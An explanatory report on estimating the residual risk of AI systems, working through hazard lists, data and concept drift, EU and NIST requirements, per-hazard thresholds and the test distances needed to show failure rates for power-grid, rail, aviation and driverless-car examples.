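# Measuring the risk that remains from AI hazards such as data drift

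## Hazards, risk and what remains after safeguards

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. The term comes from safety engineering, where the makers of machines, vehicles and railway systems list what could cause harm, reduce the risks they can, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This process does not suit AI systems well, because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules their developers wrote, and that behaviour can deteriorate when the data change. In response, researchers have catalogued "AI hazards", the underlying causes that stop an AI system from working as intended, such as wrong labels in the training data or inputs that drift away from it. These catalogues seldom include estimates of how likely or severe the harm would be. Without both estimates, nobody can tell how much risk a safeguard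 has removed, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can obtain them.

### From a fallen power line to a harm

When a power line falls on dry ground, the soil conducts poorly, so only a small current flows, often through an arc. These high-impedance faults can start wildfires. *Identification of High Impedance Faults Utilizing Recurrence Plots* (2025) explains that they are hard to detect because their currents are weak and resemble normal disturbances, and that traditional protection can miss them. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) studied a deep neural network (a model with many layers of parameters adjusted in training) that uses voltage and current measurements from a distribution grid to classify them as fault or no fault. When the network detects a fault, it alerts a human operator, who decides how to respond and can shut down the supply.

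Suppose the training data contained very few recordings of power lines lying on sand. That gap is an AI hazard. If a line then falls on sand and the network reports no fault, this is a failure, an event in which the system does not do what its makers intended. If the arc sets fire to the scrub and a house burns, the burnt house is the harm. Many failures cause no harm, because the sand is bare or a repair crew happens to drive past. A false alarm is also a failure, but its harm is a district left without electricity.

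Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses this definition for road vehicles whose sensors and algorithms can fall short even when no component has broken. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or the severity. Suppose a district has 40 high-impedance faults a year, the network misses one in ten, and one in 200 missed faults starts a serious fire. The expected frequency is 40 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.02 fires a year, or one every 50 years. If line patrols find half of the missed faults before they ignite anything, the residual frequency is 0.01 fires a year, or one every 100 years. A risk estimate would also need to include severity, because this calculation counts a fire beside a village the same as one in a gravel pit.

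Different fields use the word "hazard" for different points in the chain of causes that leads to harm. In ISO 21448, a hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. That behaviour occurs when some condition in the surroundings triggers a "functional insufficiency", a weakness of specification or performance. For example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard. The AI hazards of Schnitzer and colleagues come earlier in the chain, among the causes of the weakness. A data scientist and a vehicle engineer can therefore both report that they have "controlled the hazard" while referring to points several steps apart, and the probabilities belong to the steps between those points.

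### Twenty-four hazards in three classes

Schnitzer and colleagues compiled 24 AI hazards from the literature and classified each by the kind of method that could assess it. They drew up the list around the grid project, so it leans towards deep neural networks. They expected to extend it.

| Class | Hazards | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical (11) | Incorrect data labels; data poisoning; insufficient data representation; problems of synthetic data; over- and underfitting; unreliability in corner cases; lack of robustness; uncertainty concerns; operational data issues; data drift; concept drift | Compute a metric, sometimes automatically |
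| Socio-technical (3) | Discriminative data bias; harm to users' data privacy; lack of explainability | Compute a metric once people have settled what it should count |
| Procedural (10) | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is meant to work); inappropriate degree of automation; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; inappropriate transparency to end users; missing hardware requirements; untrustworthy data source; lack of data understanding; inappropriate data splitting; poor model design choices | Review the documented reasons for a decision |

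Technical hazards are often routine to measure. Overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training examples, appears as a gap between performance on the training data and on separate validation data. To test robustness in the grid case, engineers can add realistic noise to recorded waveforms and count how many more faults the network misses. This measures how much that kind of noise reduces performance, but not how often it occurs on a real line or what happens when it does.

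Socio-technical hazards have no uniform technical definition, so a number has meaning only after somebody has made a social judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues excluded discriminative bias from the grid case because the inputs were only voltage and current, but that seems too hasty. If most training recordings came from well-instrumented city feeders, the missed faults would fall more heavily on people in the countryside, even if the model used no personal data. No metric can determine whether that difference counts as discrimination.

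Procedural hazards come from the people who build the system. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no quantitative methods exist for them, and propose that developers justify their choices in writing and that a second person check the reasons. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on a driverless regional train, suggests requiring a stated number of independent experts to approve the model design, which gives a count of approvals but not a probability.

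The boundary between procedural and measurable hazards is less sharp than it looks in the table. Inappropriate data splitting, which includes letting test cases into the training set, is classed as procedural, yet an engineer can search both sets for duplicate recordings and count them. A more serious problem is that the ten procedural hazards, which have no accepted measure of their own, can corrupt the measures of the other fourteen if they go undetected. A leaked test set inflates every performance figure computed on it, and a badly planned performance requirement leads engineers to spend the whole test effort on the wrong quantity.

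### Why a list is not a risk assessment

Adding up scores for the 24 hazards would not measure risk, partly because hazards and failures do not correspond one to one. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of pedestrian detectors that recognise light-skinned people more reliably than dark-skinned people. The cause may be biased training data, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), the metrics the developers used to choose the model, or several of these together. Counting each cause as a separate risk would count the same missed pedestrian more than once.

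Severity is also missing, and it depends on where and when the system is used rather than on the hazard itself. The same false negative rate has different consequences in a medical system than in software that sorts job applicants. For the grid, the same rate is more serious in August next to a pine forest than in January next to a car park.

In their 2024 follow-up, Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a metric for one model may leave its effect on overall safety unclear, and that fixed thresholds for every metric could produce "a false sense of confidence". A network that misses 10 per cent of faults may be tolerable if a second protection device catches most of the remainder, but intolerable if that device relies on the same sensors. Treating one hazard can also make another worse, as when retraining for robustness lowers ordinary accuracy. In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues left a systematic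 study of quantification to future work. Their 2024 method still requires a yes-or-no judgement on whether the evidence suffices to show that each concern is absent, and a panel of experts decides whether component-level evidence is adequate. This is useful for an auditor but does not give an estimate of how often fires would occur.

### Three ways in which the data can change

Drift deserves separate treatment because it can make yesterday's measurements wrong. Write *x* for the input, here a short window of voltage and current readings, and *y* for its label, the correct answer: fault or no fault. The probability of seeing a given pair splits in two ways:

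P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) describes how common each kind of reading is, and P(y) describes how common faults are. P(y|x) is the probability that a given reading comes from a fault, and P(x|y) describes what readings look like with and without a fault. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three kinds of change according to which of these terms varies and which stays fixed.

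Data drift is a change in P(x). In its pure form, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(y|x) stays the same. A utility moves the classifier to a more humid region, where the background readings look different although any particular reading still means what it meant before. How much this hurts depends on the model as well as on the change. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) reports a related experiment, on naming the type of a fault rather than detecting one. A classifier trained on every scenario, with and without local generation such as rooftop solar, reached 91.3 per cent accuracy using one set of input features. A classifier that had never seen local generation kept 89 to 90 per cent. With a different set of features, the same change cut accuracy from 87.3 per cent to between 81 and 84. (Local generation probably also alters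 what a fault looks like, so this is not a pure case. Real changes seldom are.)

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. In storm season, for example, more lines come down, but each fallen line produces the same kind of electrical signal as those of the previous spring. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) depend on how common each class is, so a drift detector that monitors them can sound an alarm even when the classifier has not changed. Suppose the network catches 90 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of fault-free windows. If one window in a hundred contains a fault, about 48 per cent of alarms are genuine. In a calm season, with a fault in one window in a thousand, only about 8 per cent are, but the number of missed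 faults per million windows falls from 1,000 to 100. An operator who judged the danger of fire by precision would wrongly conclude that it had risen, though low precision is a real concern if staff learn to ignore alarms.

In concept drift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. After a bad fire year, the utility decides that a faint leakage current it used to tolerate is now a dangerous fault. A classifier trained under the old rule will still classify that current as tolerable, and a monitor that compares only the inputs with the training data will not detect the change, because the readings are the same as before.

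A change in P(y|x) is not enough to identify concept drift, because label shift also changes it. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so an ambiguous reading is more likely to be a real fault in storm season, when faults are more common. The definitions therefore need to specify what stays fixed. Usage also varies between sources. *CaDrift* (2026) treats covariate shift as "virtual" concept drift. The 24-item list describes concept drift as a change between inputs and "model output", which must refer to the correct output, since a fixed model's own response to a given input does not change. The list has no entry for label shift. None of the three is harmful by definition. Data or concept drift is harmful if it raises the system's errors beyond a tolerance that someone has to state.

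### Who asks for the remainder to be judged

Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union have a legal duty to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under paragraph 5 of the AI Act's *Article 9* (European Commission, official online text as consolidated in July 2026), they must bring both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the system's overall residual risk to an acceptable level. Paragraph 8 requires them to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed beforehand. The Act gives no formula for calculating risk, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific methodology for doing so in the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines.

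Under ISO 21448, road vehicle manufacturers specify acceptance criteria for the residual risk, then evaluate that risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

The United States has a voluntary counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now under revision. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should demonstrate that residual risk stays within their tolerance. They should also document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", and consider ways of tracking risks for which metrics do not yet exist. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that it is high or low. NIST is less careful in defining residual risk. One passage defines it as the risk remaining after treatment, and another as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which, read literally,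 leaves out whatever remains of a risk that a safeguard has only partly reduced.

### Variation between cases and ignorance of the rate

Any probability in such a judgement has to refer to a stated event. In "The network fails 10 per cent of the time", the percentage could refer to faults, measurement windows or days. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast, where a 40 per cent chance of rain is ambiguous until the forecaster says what the percentage refers to.

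Even once the event is defined, two kinds of uncertainty remain. Aleatory uncertainty is variation between cases. Some arcs are strong and some readings are noisy, so even if a network misses exactly one fault in ten, nobody can predict which ones it will miss. Further testing of the same network does not reduce this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the miss rate itself. If engineers stage 20 faults and the network misses two, the observed rate is 10 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. With 20 misses in 200 faults, it runs from about 6 to 15 per cent. In the invented district, before any patrols, the smaller trial is compatible with anything from one serious fire in about 400 years to one in 16 years.

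ISO distinguishes between an acceptance criterion and a validation target. An acceptance criterion can be a rate, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is the evidence needed to show with enough confidence that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour. Doubling the length of such a run gives stronger evidence that the true rate meets the criterion, but it does not make the car safer. This evidence applies to the conditions of the test, so after drift engineers may no longer know a rate they once knew well.

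Specialists take four positions on what to do about this. Schnitzer and colleagues would give each hazard its own test and acceptance criterion, and treat the hazard until it meets that criterion. Others would count failures per decision, hour or kilometre, both in trials and in service, regardless of which hazard caused them. Risk modellers want to write out the whole chain of events from hazard to harm, with a probability or frequency for each step. Sceptics argue that such probabilities mislead when nobody can check them, and would rather restrict what the system may do.

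## The view that each hazard should be tested against its own threshold

A practical reason to manage hazards one by one is that engineers can seldom measure how often a whole AI system will fail. The system often works in surroundings that nobody can specify completely. In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues argued that a statistically sound estimate of such a system's behaviour would need an impractically large number of test cases. The causes of failure are easier to detect. For example, an engineer can find wrong labels before anyone trains a model on them, when they are still easy to correct.

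There is also a precedent for leaving out an overall probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Unlike a failure caused by wear, a software error is a design mistake that recurs whenever the same conditions do, so developers follow a stricter process when an error would have more severe consequences.

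Guessing the probabilities could make the assessment worse. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) cite research showing that people tend to underestimate risks, and note that teams have a motive to do so when a high rating would delay a launch. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will fail, but that an organisation can identify the conditions that make it vulnerable. When a threshold is failed, somebody also has a specific problem to fix. If too many labels are wrong, the data team corrects them, whereas nobody can work out what to fix from an estimate of one fire in 50 years alone.

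### Four steps and four hours of interviews

*AI Hazard Management*, by Schnitzer and colleagues, turns this view into a routine that a team repeats at five stages of a system's life: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. At each stage, the team first selects from the list of 24 hazards those that can arise at that stage, then strikes out any that do not apply to the project and records why.

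Next the team assesses each remaining hazard, choosing a metric and, where possible, an acceptance criterion. If the result falls short, the team treats the hazard and measures again. It also repeats any other measurement whose result the treatment may have worsened. The team stops when every criterion is met or when it concludes that some cannot be. In the second case the developer receives a warning and has to add further safeguards, but nobody has to estimate how much risk the unmet criterion leaves. The fourth step, documentation, runs alongside the others so that an auditor can follow each decision.

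The trial of this routine on the power-grid classifier was a simulation. Schnitzer and colleagues interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert about four hazards, in three sessions totaling four hours. They dismissed discriminative bias as irrelevant. For robustness, they judged a deliberate attack on the readings extremely unlikely and concentrated on measurement noise. They proposed a limit on how far performance may drop on noisy recordings but did not say what it should be. The retraining they then describe is hypothetical, because they assume that the drop was too large.

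They considered transparency impossible to quantify, so they proposed a dashboard that shows the operator the readings behind each alarm. This would help an operator recognise a false alarm but would do little about a missed fault, which raises no alarm.

For data drift, they identified two likely sources: installation in grids with a different climate, and climate change over the years. They plan to retrain the network on data from a new location, then compare recent readings with the training data at fixed intervals and retrain if the two differ significantly. The plan doesn't specify the interval, how to measure the difference, or how large a difference is significant, and it includes no measurements from any grid.

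Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, but they did not test whether the network misses fewer faults after a team applies the routine. Their four hours of interviews show only that a team can apply it and that doing so brings up decisions the team might otherwise have skipped.

### Requirements with a yes-or-no answer

Their follow-up, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, makes the assessment step more exact. Schnitzer and colleagues call the hazards "AI safety concerns" and break each one into goals specific enough to test. For instance, "lack of robustness" has to cover fog and heavy rain for a train on an open line, but not for a vehicle that never leaves a factory hall. For each goal, they write verifiable requirements, which the evidence shows to be either true or false.

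They illustrate the method with a track detector developed for a driverless regional train in the German research project safe.trAIn. The detector marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. A common score for this task is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the detector and the label mark as track, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. If the label covers 1,000 pixels, the detector marks 900 and 800 of these coincide, the score is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. The mean IoU over a set of images is the performance indicator, PI, in the formulas below.

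**Label accuracy.** A network can often learn well despite random labelling errors, but a consistent error is more likely to teach it the wrong pattern. One annotator might mark only the metal rails, for example, and another the whole track structure. The first requirements are therefore that the labelling process follows quality guidelines and that annotators pass a test on them. An inspector must also review more than *x* per cent of the labels. To find out how much errors matter, engineers train two copies of the same model, one on accurate labels (F_acc) and one on labels they have deliberately corrupted (F_inacc). They test both on separate, accurately labelled images and require that

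|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε₁

where ε₁ is the largest difference the team will accept. Finally, they use confident learning, a statistical technique for finding labels that are probably wrong, to give each image a score. They must correct or discard every image that scores below a threshold.

Some of these requirements do not measure the errors left in the data. Suppose that *x* is 15, and that inspectors review 20 per cent of 100,000 labels and find 5 per cent of those wrong. The project passes, although about 4,000 wrong labels probably remain among the 80,000 unchecked ones. As Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge, the result of the experiment with two models carries over to the real detector only if the training set-up is the same. The real errors would also have to resemble the ones the engineers introduced.

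**Synthetic data.** Accidents are rare, so developers supplement real images with simulated or altered ones. They then need to show that the detector treats both kinds alike:

|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε₂

Δ(P_real, P_synth) ≤ ε₃

The first line compares the scores. The second compares activity inside the network. P_real and P_synth are the distributions of its neurons' activations on real and synthetic images, and Δ measures the distance between them. Schnitzer and colleagues added the second line because a comparison of scores depends heavily on which images the team chooses. Neither line sets a minimum standard, so a detector that scored 0.4 on both kinds of image would satisfy the first. Engineers can make these comparisons only for scenes for which they have real images, which excludes most of the accidents that led them to use synthetic data.

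**Robustness.** The team sets aside deliberate attacks, on condition that experts approve its reasons. It then lists the natural disturbances the train should withstand: sensor noise, bad light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortion. For each condition *i*, engineers alter real images to create a test set D_i, and require that

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i for every *i*

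Another test set comes from a "counterfactual analysis", a search for weaknesses that nobody had listed, and it must also meet its own threshold. These separate thresholds are the most useful of the train requirements because they set a minimum performance for each condition, so good results in sunshine cannot make up for bad ones in fog. They do not cover fog and a dirty lens together unless the team adds that combination as a separate condition.

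Schnitzer and colleagues meant only to illustrate the method, so they give no values for the thresholds, leaving *x*, ε and *v* as symbols, and report no measurements from the detector. They mention data drift as a concern that arises after deployment but do not work out goals or requirements for it.

They also say that the team should choose v_i with the likelihood and severity of the condition in mind, so the approach still needs the two quantities it seemed to avoid. To set the threshold for fog, somebody has to know at least roughly how often the train will meet fog and what could happen if it loses the track there. A guess about either is harder to spot in a threshold than in an explicit risk estimate.

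The train project also tried the method on obstacle detection. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation that took part. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that methods already existed for many of the concerns, including overfitting, inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. The project could not demonstrate sufficient mitigation for others, including the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, and uncertainty, which it had not addressed. This supports assessing hazards one at a time, because a good average score could have hidden all three problems. The problems are also worrying because they concern the unusual situations in which an obstacle detector is most likely to be needed.

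### Hazards that have no metric

Where a hazard comes from people's decisions, the assessor examines the record of those decisions. Zeller and Schnitzer rely on reviews and documentation for five such concerns, including poor model design and an untrustworthy data source. They note that software can generate part of the paperwork but not the evidence. Requiring approval from *n* independent experts, as suggested in the 2024 method, makes it harder for one careless reviewer to approve a flawed design, but it helps less if all *n* experts learned the same habits and overlook the same mistake.

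Murphy and Matthews propose that assessors look for facts about the organisation and the system instead of forming a single overall impression. They list 64 observable factors in seven categories and separate those that bear on likelihood from those that bear on impact. To judge how likely biased decisions are, an assessor asks whether the team has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is and how often such incidents have happened before. The frequency of data drift is one of the likelihood factors for model risks.

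As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 on a five-point scale and rises by one point for each factor that applies. In their example, a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable. Three factors apply, so the impact of a data leak rates at least 4. The ratings can then go into a formula:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

With a likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and a control effectiveness of 3, the score is 4.8. A second assessor can check whether each factor applies, which is hard to do with a colleague's intuition. But the score is not a frequency or an amount of harm, and an impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2. Experts still rate control effectiveness largely by judgement, and if they give it full marks, the formula puts the remaining risk at zero, which is not believable for any real safeguard.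 Murphy and Matthews say that the framework still needs testing in organisations to find out whether it reduces incidents.

### What a full set of passes leaves open

Suppose two utilities install the same fault classifier, and it passes every threshold at both. One utility has 40 high-impedance faults a year and the other has 400. If the classifier misses one in ten, it misses 4 faults a year at the first utility and 40 at the second, but the two hazard records could be identical. Critics can therefore object that passing every threshold does not show how much harm remains. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that addressing the concerns alone "does not provide estimations for the system's probability of causing harm".

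They reply that the results are only one part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure consisting of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A robustness result could support the claim that the detector finds the track in fog, while separate claims would cover the brakes and the operating rules.

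This is a fair account of how engineers use such evidence, but somebody still has to do the hardest part, which is to explain why a mean IoU above v_i in fog makes a collision acceptably unlikely. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that the thresholds used as proxies for the safety of AI systems are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context.

Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the safe.trAIn project considered a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand an appropriate objective, which allows one failure in every 100 situations where the function has to act. They expect evidence about the machine-learning component alone to justify only modest reliance on it, so for most safety-critical uses designers would have to add protection elsewhere, for instance by pairing the network with a conventional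 algorithm that checks it.

The objective is open to dispute. Simple estimates assume that human drivers make one error in 1,000 hours, which would be demanding to match. But Thomas and Conrad cite research in which drivers could avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

Pai offers a better answer to the objection by working downwards, from an acceptable failure rate for the system to a threshold for the network. The example is an alert that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the detection component a probability of missing the sign of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000. The network examines 12 successive images, and the component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more. If the network fails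 on each image independently with probability *p*, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches the permitted limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network must therefore have a recall (the share of real signs that it detects) of at least 0.9 in testing. Pai also calculates how much data engineers need to keep the uncertainty about the network's error rate within a chosen margin of 0.012: at least 26,393 independent samples. Unlike the thresholds in the train case, this one has a value and a traceable reason for it.

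The formula's weak point is its assumption that the network misses signs independently in each image. Successive video images resemble one another, and glare that hides a sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network succeeds or fails on all 12 images together, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate, even though the network has passed its own threshold. Pai recognises that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements. Engineers must then verify these requirements on realistic sequences, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the whole component. Pai adds that *p* can change if the inputs drift, so the calculation holds only while their distribution is stable.

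Failures also cluster by weather and light. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) found this in *CUBICS* with a detector for road scenes. It detected 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the test images, a recall of 0.65, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector would pass a single recall threshold of 0.6, but if each condition had its own threshold of 0.6, it would fail the one for fog at dawn or dusk.

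Herd and colleagues divide the operational design domain into situations, estimate performance in each, and weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. For fog at dawn or dusk the estimate is 0.25, slightly above the observed 5 in 22, because the calculation starts from a neutral assumption that pulls estimates from small samples towards one half. They class this as a situation where recall appears adequate but the evidence is thin, and recommend either more testing or a restriction on use. Saying that recall appears adequate is too generous, because even with only 22 cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the overall figure.

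Testing every situation separately soon leaves too little data for each one. Ten conditions with two possible values each make 1,024 situations, and only one of these test images showed a truck on a foggy night (the detector missed it). Herd and colleagues intend their estimates to contribute to a wider safety case, but so far they have tried the method only on single components, not on a chain of them. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so after drift an estimate can look precise but describe performance that the detector no longer achieves.

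## The view that failure rates should be measured by testing and use

Wrong labels, sensor noise or a new climate can each make a fault classifier miss a fallen power line, and the result for the utility is the same. Reliability engineers therefore start from the failures. They treat the system as a black box, run it under realistic conditions, and divide the number of failures by the exposure, measured in decisions, hours or kilometres. The count includes failures from hazards that nobody thought to list. It also shows the difference between a utility with 4 missed faults a year and one with 40, even if both pass every threshold.

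One might object that a trained network has no failure probability, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Pai replies that the chance lies in which inputs the network meets:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) P(x), summed over all possible inputs *x*

Here 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets *x* right, and P(x) is the probability of meeting *x* in use. The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. Data drift changes P(x), so it can raise or lower the failure rate even if the network's parameters stay the same.

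Nobody can compute this sum for a camera or a power grid, so engineers estimate it from a sample. Herd and colleagues describe a safe way to collect one, called shadow mode, in which a component makes decisions during normal operation but nothing acts on them. Somebody still has to find out which decisions were wrong, and the count omits any fault that the classifier misses and nobody notices, such as one that burns out on bare sand.

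### How far to drive without a failure

Suppose a manufacturer will accept at most one dangerous event per million kilometres. To work out how far the test cars must drive, engineers usually assume that events follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant average rate. If the rate is A per kilometre and the cars drive τ kilometres, the expected number of events is Aτ, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

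P(k) = e^(−Aτ) (Aτ)ᵏ / k!

The probability of seeing none is e^(−Aτ). Let A be the highest acceptable rate. The engineers want a car at that limit to pass the test by luck with a probability of at most α, so they require

e^(−Aτ) ≤ α, which gives τ ≥ −ln(α) / A

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the cars must cover about 3.0 million kilometres without an event. A car with an event rate above the limit is even less likely to pass than one exactly at the limit.

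The engineers can also allow an event or two if they drive further. With one event allowed, they need e^(−Aτ)(1 + Aτ) ≤ 0.05, which requires about 4.7 million kilometres of driving. The table gives the distances for a limit of one event per million kilometres at 95 per cent confidence, and the chance that a car with a rate below the limit passes.

| Events allowed | Distance needed (million km) | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
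|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% | 97% |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but a car ten times safer than required still fails it about a quarter of the time.

A pass at 95 per cent confidence does not mean that the car's design has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable. If a manufacturer tested 100 designs that were all very slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass even though none was acceptable. To calculate the probability that a particular design is acceptable, engineers must also assume, before any testing, how good such designs tend to be.

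### Unintended braking, from hazard to verdict

ISO 21448 applies this calculation to automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the example step by step in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

The dangerous behaviour is braking for an obstacle that is not there. A car behind may then hit the braking car, or a passenger may fall. Drivers cannot generally avoid such a rear-end collision, and it can cause harm, so the standard requires engineers to analyse the behaviour further.

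Next they need a benchmark. The example uses human driving: unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions so that the requirement comes out strict. Take an invented country where cars cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the acceptance criterion becomes one unintended braking per 4 million kilometres. (The standard also provides for a correction for collisions in which the human driver had good reason to brake.)

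This benchmark is strict because it counts every false braking as if it caused a collision, though on an empty road it causes none. It is also lenient, because emergency braking cannot prevent every human collision, and Betschinske and colleagues read the example as requiring that the system cause no more collisions than it could prevent. If it could prevent only half, the allowance should also be halved, and they suggest an extra factor for this. Comparison with human collisions is only one of several principles that the standard permits for setting an acceptable level.

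At 95 per cent confidence, the criterion of one event per 4 million kilometres requires 12 million kilometres of driving without unintended braking. The distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard sets no minimum level and uses 67 per cent in its own example. That would reduce the distance to about 4.4 million kilometres, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three. At 99 per cent the distance would be 18.4 million kilometres, about 4.2 times as far as at 67 per cent. (Betschinske and colleagues give the increase as 4.6 times, which corresponds to a starting level of 63 per cent.) Two manufacturers could therefore both report meeting the same criterion when one had driven four times as far as the other.

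The system passes if the cars complete the distance without any unintended braking. If it fails, the engineers may have to modify it and begin a new test, depending on how severe the event could have been.

Testers must not keep driving in the hope of a better result. Suppose they plan for 3.0 million kilometres with no events, against a limit of one event per million kilometres. They see one event, then decide to continue to 4.7 million and accept the car if there are no more. Either distance would be correct for a test planned that way from the start, but switching between them gives a car at the limit two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Making trivial changes to the car and starting a new test each time has a larger effect. After five attempts, a car at the limit has a 23 per cent chance of having passed at least once.

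For highly automated vehicles, the same derivation gives test distances that are too long to drive in practice. Betschinske and colleagues find that every proposed way to shorten the test has gaps or substantial drawbacks.

### Flight hours and runway signs

In civil aviation, the more severe a failure's effect, the lower its permitted rate. A safety assessment identifies the worst credible effect of each failure, then sets a maximum average probability for it, usually per flight hour. For a "minor" failure, one that causes passengers discomfort or slightly increases the crew's workload, Pai gives a maximum of one in 1,000 flight hours.

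Engineers have traditionally divided such a budget among pieces of hardware using a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could cause a larger one. Pai also includes a neural network's missed detections in the tree. In the runway-sign example, a failure of the alert counts as minor because the pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The network would need a stricter target if the aircraft relied on it alone.

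A limit of one failure per 1,000 flight hours allows 4 × 10⁻³ failures per four-hour flight. The fault tree assigns a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to missed signs. The aircraft encounters two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this figure to get the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

Under the zero-failure formula, verifying that limit directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 taxi operations past a No Entry sign without one miss. This would be laborious but conceivable, especially with recorded video. It is conceivable only because the failure is minor, so the permitted rate is relatively high. Each tenfold reduction in that rate requires ten times as many operations.

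The target failure rate also needs a defined unit, such as misses per sign or misses per taxi operation. A network that misses one sign per 5,000 taxi operations will miss two per 5,000 if the airline moves to airports where crews pass four signs instead of two, even if it recognises each sign as well as before.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance for researchers to measure their crash rates in public service. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

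| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figures for injuries of any kind imply about 183 crashes. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate, computed by the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses, is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below the human rate. There were only about three serious crashes, and the interval for their rate is about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. The upper limit is about 14 times the lower, but still less than a sixth of the human rate for serious crashes.

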